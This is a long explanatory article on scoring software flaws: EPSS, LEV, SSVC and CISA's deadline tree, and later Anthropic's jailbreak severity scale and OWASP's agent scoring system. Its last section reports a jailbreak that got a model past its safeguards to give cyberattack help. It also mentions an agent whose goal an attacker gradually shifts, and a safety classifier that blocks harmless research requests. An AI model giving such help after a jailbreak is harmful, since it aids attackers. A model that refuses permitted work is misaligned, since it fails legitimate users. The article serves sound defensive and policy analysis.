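Every probability in the table is right, yet only 60 of the 285 attacked flaws, or 21%, scored 0.5 or more. Nearly half scored 0.015. Each low-scoring flaw is unlikely to be attacked, but there are thousands of them, so attackers will hit some. The model would still be useful, because a firm could cover 53% of the attacked flaws by fixing the 10% of all flaws that scored 0.10 or more.

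But rarity can't be the whole explanation. In version 3's own test, 67.8% of the attacked flaws met a threshold of 0.36, which is a fairly high score. Something else must account for much of the gap between 67.8% and 19.9%.

Part of the gap comes from the age of the scores. The KEV catalog already had 866 entries when version 3's developers collected their data, which ran to the end of 2022. So about 70% of the 1,226 flaws were listed before version 3 existed, and the researchers were mostly testing two weaker models that FIRST has since replaced.

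The two sources also record different things. In December 2022, EPSS's sensors detected attempts to exploit only about half of the flaws in the KEV catalog, and the catalog covered just 5.9% of the flaws with detected attempts. EPSS estimates what those sensors will detect. If a spy agency uses a flaw against three government offices, the flaw may enter the KEV catalog even though no sensor detected the attack.

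The listing date is a third problem, because the government lists a flaw after somebody has confirmed an attack, which may be long after attackers began. In that case, EPSS had more time and evidence to raise its score, so the test was easier for EPSS. If the flaw was a zero-day, which attackers use before anyone has published it, the government may list it on the day it gets a CVE number, so no model that scores published CVEs could have given a warning. The monthly snapshots could also miss a score that rose and fell within a few weeks.

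A smaller check suggests that newer versions still give poor warning. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) looked at 245 flaws that the government added to the catalog in 2025. About 83% had an EPSS score when a firm would have had to decide. A threshold of 1% would have caught about a third of the flaws, and a threshold of 10% about a fifth. The post gives few details of its method, and elsewhere it reports that the 10% threshold missed half, which is inconsistent with catching a fifth. Even so, versions 1 and 2 are unlikely to explain its results.

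Jay Jacobs, who leads the work on EPSS, grants in JupiterOne's *EPSS Exploration Of Exploits* that it will give very low scores to some flaws that attackers go on to exploit, and he asks critics to compare it with practical alternatives. By that standard, EPSS beats CVSS for a firm that can fix only a small share of its flaws. But a low EPSS score is a bad reason to ignore a flaw that somebody has already confirmed is under attack.

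### What the sensors miss

The Software Engineering Institute, whose researchers criticised the CVSS formula in 2018, also had doubts about EPSS. Its vulnerability team published an assessment of EPSS version 2 (CERT/CC, 2022) by Jonathan Spring, who had led the CVSS critique and belonged to the EPSS committee.

Spring approved of the mathematics. Unlike CVSS, EPSS produces a real probability. But he objected to FIRST's description of it as the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the wild. In his account, "exploited" meant that a detector's signature had matched an attempt over a network, and "in the wild" meant on the networks of customers who shared data through two security companies. Only about 10% of CVEs had a signature, so the sensors couldn't have recorded an attack on the other 90%.

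This matters less to a firm whose network resembles those customers' networks. Spring guessed that the customers were mostly mid-sized commercial offices in North America with ordinary mail servers and Windows computers. He wrote that EPSS wasn't good for protecting the networks that run equipment in infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. He also noted that EPSS regularly gave low scores to flaws in internet-connected devices that attackers were known to be exploiting. He advised firms to test the scores against their own records before relying on them.

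He also complained that EPSS was open only in that anyone could attend meetings and ask questions. A handful of people had the code and data, and the committee had no formal power over the model. One or two key members could have ended the service by leaving or by charging for the data.

Later versions of EPSS address some of these objections. Version 3 added two sources of attack data, and version 4 began to use detections on individual computers, which can catch attacks that never cross a monitored network. Jacobs and colleagues published the method, but the data and code remain private. Empirical Security now provides long-term support, so EPSS depends less on volunteers and more on one company. The company's *Empirical Foundation* notes that EPSS runs on donated data and leaves out live attack reports, which the company's paid model includes.

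EPSS also doesn't measure damage, and FIRST says that it isn't a complete picture of risk. Spring thought that a firm using all the CVSS metric groups properly would probably do better than one using EPSS alone. He advised treating a high EPSS score as evidence of threat and feeding it into a broader method. EPSS contains nothing about a particular firm either. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* concedes that EPSS doesn't cover which machines a firm runs or which ones an attacker can reach, and the company sells models that do.

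### Adding up past forecasts

FIRST's guidance describes EPSS as "pre-threat intelligence", meant for flaws not yet seen under attack. The builders tried including past attacks as an input, but the model then gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, including flaws that attackers might well use next. So they left past attacks out, and a flaw's score doesn't automatically rise after an attack. Version 3 did use some information about past attacks, since a KEV listing was one of its 1,477 inputs.

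Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, proposed a way to estimate whether attackers have already exploited a flaw. Peter Mell worked on it at NIST, and Spring had by then moved to CISA. Their formula, LEV, takes the EPSS score at the start of each 30-day window since the flaw's first score and works out the chance that the flaw escaped attack in all of them:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

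Here p₁ is the score for the first window, p₂ for the second, and so on. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, the formula scales its score down. Suppose a flaw scores 0.10 in one month and 0.13 in the next. The chance of no attack in either month is 0.90 × 0.87, or 0.78, so the probability of at least one attack is 0.22.

Small probabilities can add up to a large one. A flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for WordPress websites, had 20 windows between May 2023 and December 2024. Its highest score was 0.16, and most were around 0.05. The chance that it went unexploited in all 20 windows was 0.30, so its LEV was 0.70. A team looking at any month's EPSS score would have considered an attack unlikely, even though, according to the formula, one had probably already happened by the end of the period.

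The formula assumes that the monthly chances can be multiplied, which may be wrong even if every score is right. Imagine 100 flaws that each score 0.05 every month for 20 months. If attackers pick five flaws at random each month, about 64 of the 100 will have been attacked by the end. If they use the same five every month, only five will have been attacked. In both cases the scores are calibrated and the formula gives each flaw an LEV of 0.64. Since attackers tend to return to flaws that work, LEV could be far too high for many of the others. Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound, arguing that EPSS underrates flaws with a history of attacks, but they also list false independence and poor calibration among the possible sources of error.

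Their totals vary a great deal depending on which CVEs are counted. The formula implies that attackers had exploited 1.5% of CVEs published since version 3 came out, but 14.6% of all CVEs, more than twice the share that EPSS's sensors had recorded by the end of 2022. Mell and Spring blame the less accurate scores from versions 1 and 2 for some of the error. They say the formula's margin of error is unknown because testing it requires attack records that aren't public.

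A list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 would also miss more than 40% of the KEV catalog. Mell and Spring therefore recommend LEV as a supplement. Their combined score for a flaw is 1 if it is in the KEV catalog, and otherwise the higher of its EPSS score and its LEV. This makes sense for flaws in the catalog, where direct evidence replaces a forecast. For other flaws, a high LEV is better treated as a reason to look for signs of an attack than as proof of one.

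### Drift

A model that learns from past attacks loses accuracy as attacks change, which statisticians call drift. Empirical Security reported, without giving a figure for the loss, that version 3's accuracy had "slowly and just slightly degraded" over two years, though it still easily beat version 2.

Some of the causes are mundane. Some data sources stopped updating, and version 4 dropped several of them. The NVD has also fallen behind and leaves more flaws unanalysed than it used to. For those flaws, version 4 takes information from the CVE records.

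An influx of new vulnerabilities can also make the scores poorly calibrated. Suppose attackers exploit 100 of the 1,000 flaws that score 0.10. If researchers then publish another 1,000 flaws that also score 0.10, and attackers still have time for only 100, the correct probability falls to 0.05. The model may still rank flaws as well as before, but every firm that uses the score as a probability will overestimate its risk until the builders recalibrate the model.

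Updating the model causes a different problem for firms that use a fixed threshold. When version 4 added thousands of flaws that malware exploits, the amount of work a given threshold required changed. Empirical Security's *EPSS* explains that the probability depends on the attack activity in the training data. A firm that fixes everything above 10% could therefore have a different queue the morning after an update, even though its flaws and attackers had not changed.

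Firms' use of EPSS could change the pattern of attacks. Jacobs and colleagues raise the possibility that attackers could turn to low-scoring flaws if defenders stop fixing them, or plant misleading posts and code to move the scores. They knew of no evidence that either had happened.

AI may speed all of this up. CSO Online (2026) reported that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos change how fast people can find and exploit software flaws. The article quotes Anthropic's advice to security teams, which is to patch everything in the KEV catalog and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* points out that the company giving this advice has a model that can find thousands of new exploitable flaws in working software, many two or three decades old. EPSS can't score such a flaw until it has a CVE number.

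Faster attacks would weaken the model's best evidence. Published attack code raises a score greatly, and it is most useful for prediction when it appears before the attacks. If attackers can use AI to write their own code within hours of a flaw's publication, the attacks may come before any public code, web references or social media posts. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, some security leaders already consider EPSS obsolete for similar reasons, while others think the surge in new flaws makes it essential.

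Version 5's results give the second group some support, since the model ranked exploited flaws far better than chance in May 2026, during the surge. But that test covered all published CVEs, including old flaws that attackers have used for years, and a model could do well on those while missing new attacks that start within hours. Testing the model separately on flaws published in the previous month would show whether AI has made first attacks harder to forecast.

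## What replaced severity scores in deciding what to fix first?

CVSS rates how severe a flaw is and EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it, but neither determines what to do about it. Users usually pick a threshold and fix everything above it. In 2019, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, several of whom had criticised the CVSS formula, developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that outputs an action instead of a number. The US government now bases its patching deadlines for civilian agencies on a version of SSVC.

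### Whose decision it is

SSVC is designed around the different decisions people make about a vulnerability. A software company decides whether to write a patch, a hospital decides whether to install it, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC decides whether to warn the public. These groups have different priorities, as do an airline and a maker of word processors. In version 2 of SSVC, each group therefore has its own decision tree, and any difference between trees should have a documented reason (Spring, Householder et al., 2021, *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*).

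In an SSVC decision tree, the user answers a few questions, such as whether anybody has already exploited the flaw, and each combination of answers leads to one action, from "defer" to "immediate". A tree typically fits in a table of 30 to 100 rows, so anyone can look up why a flaw got its result. EPSS also uses decision trees, but a computer fits those to attack records, whereas people write an SSVC tree to record how they want to decide.

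Spring and colleagues argue that numbers help most when there are data for the decision and people agree on how to measure. A child's temperature is their example of a useful number, since parents who see 105°F go straight to the hospital. They argue that vulnerabilities meet neither condition, and give the example of a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9. The designers of CVSS accepted errors of up to half a point, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the flaw has about a 40% chance of being Critical. A team that sets deadlines by severity band would treat it only as High.

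### One flaw through the federal tree

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets patching rules for civilian agencies. Its newest rule, Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, has a tree with four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines them:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it over a network such as the internet?
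- Is the flaw automatable, meaning that an attacker can reliably automate every step from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does the attacker get total control of the software, or only partial control?

The answers lead to these deadlines:

| Exposed | Automatable | Control | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
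| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

"Next upgrade" means the fix can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The forensic check is a search for signs that someone has already broken in.

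In October 2026, CISA told agencies to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that an attacker could use them to take control of a web server without a password. *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting them. On an agency's public website, the flaws are known to be exploited, the machine is exposed and the attacker gets total control. For that combination, the table gives three days and a forensic check, whether or not the attack is automatable. CISA gave agencies until Thursday, October 29.

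An agency would have to fix the same flaw on an internal server within 3 days if attackers can automate its exploitation, and within 14 days if they can't. The agency could also take its public server off the internet so that it no longer counts as exposed, which might give the agency more time.

The tree never adds up its answers, so it does no arithmetic on ordinal grades. No set of weights could reproduce the table. Suppose one flaw is in the KEV catalog but isn't automatable and gives only partial control, while a second isn't in the catalog but is automatable and gives total control. On an internal machine, the deadline is 14 days for the first flaw and 60 days for the second. On a machine exposed to the internet, the first deadline stays at 14 days and the second falls to 3. In a points system, exposure would add the same amount to both flaws, so it couldn't reverse their order. The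 reversal makes sense because an attacker can use the second flaw to take over every exposed machine automatically.

People still had to choose what goes in each cell, and someone could reasonably argue that 60 days should be 30. But they can change one cell without affecting the others, whereas changing a weight in the CVSS version 3.1 formula changes the scores of many vulnerabilities.

### What SSVC leaves unsolved

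One of the two limits CERT/CC lists for SSVC is that people find numbers comforting, even when the precision is false. For organisations that must have a number, it suggests labelling the four outcomes 1 to 4, or 2, 5.5, 8 and 9.5 to match the CVSS range. It warns that people may then misuse the labels as numbers, and that somebody would probably average them.

The second limit is that SSVC needs local information. A full tree includes questions about safety and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's work, which some organisations can't answer reliably. CERT/CC suggests that a body such as NIST could publish default advice for them. An earlier CISA tree included questions about effects on an organisation's mission and on public well-being. The tree in BOD 26-04 has only one local question, whether the machine is exposed. That makes it much easier to use, but it gives a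 server that pays pensions the same deadline as one that publishes a canteen menu. The directive also classes a denial-of-service attack as partial control, however important the service is.

CISA publishes the answers to the other three questions for every CVE. Some may be wrong, since they come from the same programme that scored a curl flaw 9.1 and then 3.4. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for disagreement than a form with eight metrics, but one wrong answer can still matter. If an exposed flaw gives total control and isn't in the catalog, the answer on automation determines whether the fix is due in 3 days or 14.

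The biggest gap is evidence that these systems work. Spring and colleagues called their decision trees "hypotheses" that needed testing before anyone could consider them fit for use. Four years later, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* described itself as the first large comparison of SSVC and its rivals tied to real outcomes. It found that SSVC, like CVSS, put too many of the 600 Microsoft flaws studied in the high-priority groups. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, applied SSVC, CVSS, EPSS and a Lockheed Martin system to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. The four systems gave widely different results, but that doesn't show which is right. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin.

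SSVC is also hard to test fairly. One of its inputs is whether attackers are already using a flaw, so it will rank the flaws in the KEV catalog highly, and checking it against the catalog is partly circular. A better test would count how many of the flaws it marked for deferral were exploited before they were fixed.

### How the federal deadlines changed

Federal deadlines based on severity go back at least to 2015, when the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems. In April 2019, CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced that rule with deadlines of 15 days for Critical flaws and 30 for High ones, again only on internet-facing systems.

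In November 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the KEV catalog. A flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear fix to be listed. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021, and the rule covered internal systems too. CISA explained that attackers had used less than 4% of all CVEs, and that they often combined several flaws with lower scores to get into a network. Attackers were using 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days.

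BOD 26-04, which CISA issued on June 10, 2026, revoked both directives and replaced them with the four questions. BOD 19-02's severity deadlines had remained in force until that day, because BOD 22-01 added to that directive without replacing it. But for more than four years CISA had also been telling agencies to fix known exploited flaws first, whatever their scores, and had set binding deadlines for fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* is therefore only partly right to describe the new directive as the end of a period in which CVSS scores had driven prioritization.

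The agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. Each deadline runs from when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog or when the agency finds it on one of its machines, whichever comes first. If CISA adds a flaw that an agency had been allowed to defer, the deadline shortens.

### Why three days, and whether agencies can manage it

CISA (2026) said that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. In a blog post quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA's Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, the lead author of the SSVC report, wrote that AI was vastly increasing how fast people discover flaws. They also cited Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and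 that the median time to fully fix one had risen to 43 days.

Agencies can put off most of the work in exchange for fixing the most urgent vulnerabilities quickly. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The payment-card threshold lets firms put off almost nothing. Even at 1%, though, an agency with 50,000 open findings would have 500 to fix in three days.

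According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, Butera told reporters that agencies should be able to meet the deadline and that CISA hadn't chosen 24 hours for that reason. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious". He expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up.

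The forensic check makes the deadline harder to meet. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended timetable. Within two hours of a listing, an agency should work out whether it is affected and call in its response team. It should collect evidence and apply critical patches within 24 hours, analyse the evidence by the end of the second day and finish a report by the end of the third. These are calendar days, so after a Friday evening listing the team would have to work through the weekend. The check is still worth having because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside and, if CISA's 2021 figures hold, attackers begin using half of the flaws they exploit within two days of disclosure.

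The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also said the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. The second gap may be large. VulnCheck's broader list of exploited flaws, which includes the whole KEV catalog, has 4,599 CVEs, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). The KEV catalog had 1,226 entries when Koscinski and her colleagues tested EPSS against it. If an exploited flaw is missing from the catalog, the other three answers still count, but on an internal machine it could wait for the next upgrade.

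Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust objected in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* that the tree rates the damage to one component but not what an attacker can reach from it. An attacker who takes over a minor machine might find an administrator's password on it and use it to reach everything else. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing such access, so it has an interest in this objection, but the objection is a good one. Hellsten and colleagues likewise note that in industrial networks an attacker's movement between machines often matters more than the severity of any single flaw. A fifth question about privileged access would fix this in theory, but it would double the table to 32 rows and require agencies to map their own networks. Many organisations can't supply that kind of local information.

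### What happens when a score becomes a rule

In guidance on BOD 19-02 describing its practice as of June 2022, CISA called CVSS base scores alone "insufficient to drive prioritization" but said it would keep using them to set deadlines because the directive required it. The deadlines lasted another four years. There was evidence against them even before the first federal severity deadline in 2015, because Allodi and Massacci had already published their comparison of scores with real attacks.

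A rule's meaning can also change without anyone rewriting the rule. Under BOD 19-02, CISA used the latest version of CVSS. Heartbleed, for example, was rated Medium in version 2 and High in version 3, so the rule would have set no deadline for it under version 2 and a 30-day deadline under version 3. The payment-card industry has likewise kept its threshold of 4.0 through three more releases of CVSS.

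Such thresholds survive partly because they are easy to check. An auditor can see that a flaw scores 4.3 without knowing anything about attackers or the merchant's network. Replacing the number would require agreeing on another standard that thousands of companies can prove they meet. Officials also don't get blamed for keeping the old rule.

Once a score triggers a penalty, people focus on meeting the score requirement. An agency that missed a BOD 19-02 deadline had three working days to complete a plan explaining the delay, and CISA sent scorecards to its leadership and monthly reports to the White House budget office. CISA judged the 2015 rule a success because the number of critical flaws more than 30 days old had fallen substantially. The drop is a real improvement, but it measures compliance with the threshold, not whether fewer attackers got in. A merchant likewise has an incentive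 to fix a flaw scored 4.3 that nobody attacks before one scored 3.9 that somebody does. Scanner alerts had even led some curl users to delete parts of their operating systems.

The new federal rule is better designed in this respect. An agency that wants a longer deadline can take the machine off the internet, which makes it safer, whereas arguing a CVSS score down from 7.0 to 6.9 doesn't. An agency could still mislabel a machine as internal, but it must count the machine as exposed if any of its scanning methods finds it exposed.

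Other rules have to be updated separately. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for government use, and most certified providers still followed an older process based on monthly scans. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to require new rules, based on exposure and threat, from June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after BOD 26-04 came out, it called the old process insufficient and moved the date to December 7, 2026. Providers that haven't switched by March 7, 2027 will lose their certification. Without that change, providers could have kept using the old process for a year and a half after the directive came out. FedRAMP also tells providers to assume that a flaw is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't, so a provider that wants more time has to justify it.

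The new triggers can also stay in force after their evidence is out of date. A flaw that attackers used once, years ago, stays on the KEV list unless the vendor's patch causes a worse problem than the flaw. It therefore keeps a deadline of 14 days or less for as long as the rule stands. Companies may copy the deadlines too. CISA encourages them to adopt the approach, while Wiley Rein worries that people will mistake the table for a schedule that every organisation should follow. That would defeat the purpose of SSVC, which was to give different organisations different decision trees.

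The directive has a safeguard that BOD 19-02 lacked. It requires CISA to formally reassess the deadlines against data every fiscal year, according to the text reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

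## Do the new ratings for jailbreaks and AI agents repeat these faults?

On June 12, 2026, two days after CISA stopped using severity scores to set patching deadlines, the US government restricted two AI models because of a jailbreak whose severity was disputed. The dispute led Anthropic to publish a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. OWASP already had a scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS. A CJS level is based on a sum of points, and an AIVSS score is calculated by doing further arithmetic on a CVSS score, so the objection to doing arithmetic on grades applies to both.

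### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 as a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, inside or outside the United States, using export controls it had never before applied to an AI model.

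The order also covered a second model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, Anthropic then ran tests in which several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstrations. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI,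 the US government's AI testing centre, verified that figure.

Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to judge jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported that the company was drafting a common rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. With a rubric, both sides could have known in June which facts to look for, such as how many tasks the jailbreak worked on or whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, though the rubric couldn't have settled those facts.

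### Four axes and a floor

An assessor using CJS scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct attack tasks it works on | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
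| Ease of weaponization | How little human effort turns it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain it | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | Already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor assigns CJS-0 without scoring anything else. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic's examples range from a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) to a sample database attack copied from common tutorials (CJS-0).

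Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the points understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include cases where a jailbreak uncovers a serious new flaw in widely used software, will take a long time to fix, or becomes worse when combined with others.

Despite its name, CJS is closer to measuring risk than severity. The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how quickly the jailbreak could lead to real attacks, which is a rough judgement of likelihood. A CVSS base score has no equivalent to discoverability, and its users have spent years adding that kind of information from other sources. CJS therefore avoids the most common complaint about CVSS, if its judgements of likelihood are sound.

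The rule for discoverability gives some reason for doubt, because a jailbreak can score zero if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, even though somebody else could still find it. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request, after six hours of testing, according to CNAS. If the institute had reported it in confidence, the jailbreak could have scored zero, although another capable team might have needed only six hours too. The time it takes to find a jailbreak is better evidence of its discoverability than whether the finder kept it confidential.

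Capability gain has a different weakness. Anthropic asks whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", so one that only makes beginners competent scores lower. That makes sense if the worst attacks come from experts, but past software attacks show that tools for less skilled people can matter a great deal. Attackers exploited most of the flaws included in exploit kits, which criminals could buy ready-made. A jailbreak that gave a hundred thousand beginners the equivalent of an exploit kit might do more harm than one that saved a few experts a week of work. Breadth doesn't capture the number of people helped either, because it counts tasks.

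### A baseline that moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. It imagines that somebody jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, the jailbreak rates as serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak falls to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing.

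This is a sensible way to count harm, because a model that tells an attacker only what any scanner would reveal hasn't helped the attacker. Unlike a CVSS base score, a CJS level goes out of date, and it isn't recalculated daily like an EPSS score. A CJS-3 from last spring might be a CJS-1 by now, so the level means little without its date.

It also means little without a list of the tools the assessor compared. In June, the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak depended largely on Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same. If that finding is right, the capability gain was small and export controls were a drastic response. But Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests, and two of the comparison models were its own. A developer that releases a slightly stronger model every few months also raises the baseline each time, so every jailbreak might score a small gain over the previous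 release even if the gain over two years was very large.

Suppose two rival companies' models are equally good at finding flaws, and each has a jailbreak that unlocks this ability. If an assessor rating each jailbreak counts the other jailbroken model among the tools attackers already have, both jailbreaks score zero because neither adds anything. Yet fixing both would take the ability away from attackers. The assessor could avoid this by comparing each model only with tools that work without a jailbreak, but then the rating would overstate what attackers gain when the other jailbreak is public.

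A fixed baseline would not be better, because a scale that rated Log4Shell as severe forever would soon fill up with CJS-4s that nobody needed to worry about. A developer could reduce the problem with a moving baseline by publishing the date and the comparison models with every level, and by also comparing against the tools available on some fixed date. The second comparison would show how far attackers' abilities had risen in total.

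### When adding the points is sound

Adding points is easier to justify in CJS than it was in the CVSS formula. Anthropic describes the CJS levels as exponential, and a sum of points can make sense on an exponential scale, as in car safety.

This works only if a point multiplies harm by the same amount wherever it comes from. Suppose two jailbreaks have tied scores that match except that the first has an extra point for capability gain and the second has an extra point for discoverability. If a point of capability gain doubles the harm and a point of discoverability multiplies it by ten, the second jailbreak is five times as harmful as the first, and if the multipliers are swapped, the reverse is true. Only evidence about harm could show whether the tie is right.

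The closest evidence comes from software. In Allodi and Massacci's data, the attack rate was twice as high for flaws with public attack code as for flaws without it, and there was a further 19-fold rise for flaws included in an exploit kit. Jailbreaks may behave differently, and part of the 19-fold rise must come from kit sellers choosing flaws that worked. Still, a score that added one point for each step would have put the levels in the right order but badly misstated the gaps between them.

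Anthropic also hasn't specified how many times "several times" is. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, a CJS-4 is as serious as nine CJS-2s, and a team with twenty CJS-2s to fix should probably do those before a single CJS-4. If each level is ten times as serious, the CJS-4 is as serious as a hundred CJS-2s and should come first. Users can at least tell from the word "exponential" that they shouldn't average the levels, whereas the 0 to 10 scale gave CVSS users no such hint.

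The rule that ends scoring when the capability gain is zero fits the idea of multiplying, since anything times zero is zero. It also gives the lowest step on that axis a large effect on the score. A jailbreak that is public, effortless and works on nearly everything is CJS-0 if it gives no capability gain, but even the slightest gain adds the full points from the other three axes. Two assessors who disagree only about whether the gain is tiny or zero could therefore give very different scores, and the moving baseline makes that disagreement likely.

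The sum can also be too low. A technique that works on one vulnerability gets no points for breadth, even if that vulnerability would let an attacker into half the world's servers. This is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level by judgement, but Anthropic doesn't allow lowering a level when the sum is too high. That rule usefully makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result. However, exaggeration also does harm. Legitimate users lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. When it returned, Anthropic's larger safety margin blocked more harmless requests, and Resilient Cyber's author ran into the classifier while looking for research papers on jailbreaks.

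### How AIVSS scores an agent

OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS, which rates flaws in AI agents, on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw in a reporting tool, which is dangerous in an ordinary program but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor.

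The assessor first gives the flaw a CVSS version 4.0 score, then scores ten factors at 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The factors are:

- acting without human approval
- the power of the agent's tools
- control through natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- opacity, meaning that people can't trace its decisions
- memory that lasts between sessions
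- the ability to take on different identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to change itself

The scores go into this formula:

Agent part = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + agent part) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown that an attack works and 0.50 if there is no known attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. Without evidence, the assessor uses 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor.

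In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, or Low, and the factors add up to 6.5. The agent part is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, so the total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1, or High. OWASP says the agent is the main problem in a case like this, and limiting what it can do will help more than patching the flaw.

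The formula starts at the CVSS score and covers part of the distance to 10. The more agent-like the system is, the less the flaw itself matters:

| Factor sum | Flaw with CVSS 2.0 | Flaw with CVSS 5.0 | Flaw with CVSS 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 (Low) | 5.0 (Medium) | 8.0 (High) |
| 6.5 | 7.0 (High) | 8.2 (High) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| 9.0 | 9.0 (Critical) | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) |

These figures use the default threat multiplier and no mitigation. OWASP's ten worked examples have factor sums between 6.5 and 9.5, so the lower rows aren't extreme. Nearly every flaw in an agent with a sum of 9.0 is rated Critical. This may be a fair warning about the agent, but it doesn't help the team that maintains it choose which of fifty flaws to fix first. OWASP still tells users to set priorities by the AIVSS ranking, not the CVSS one.

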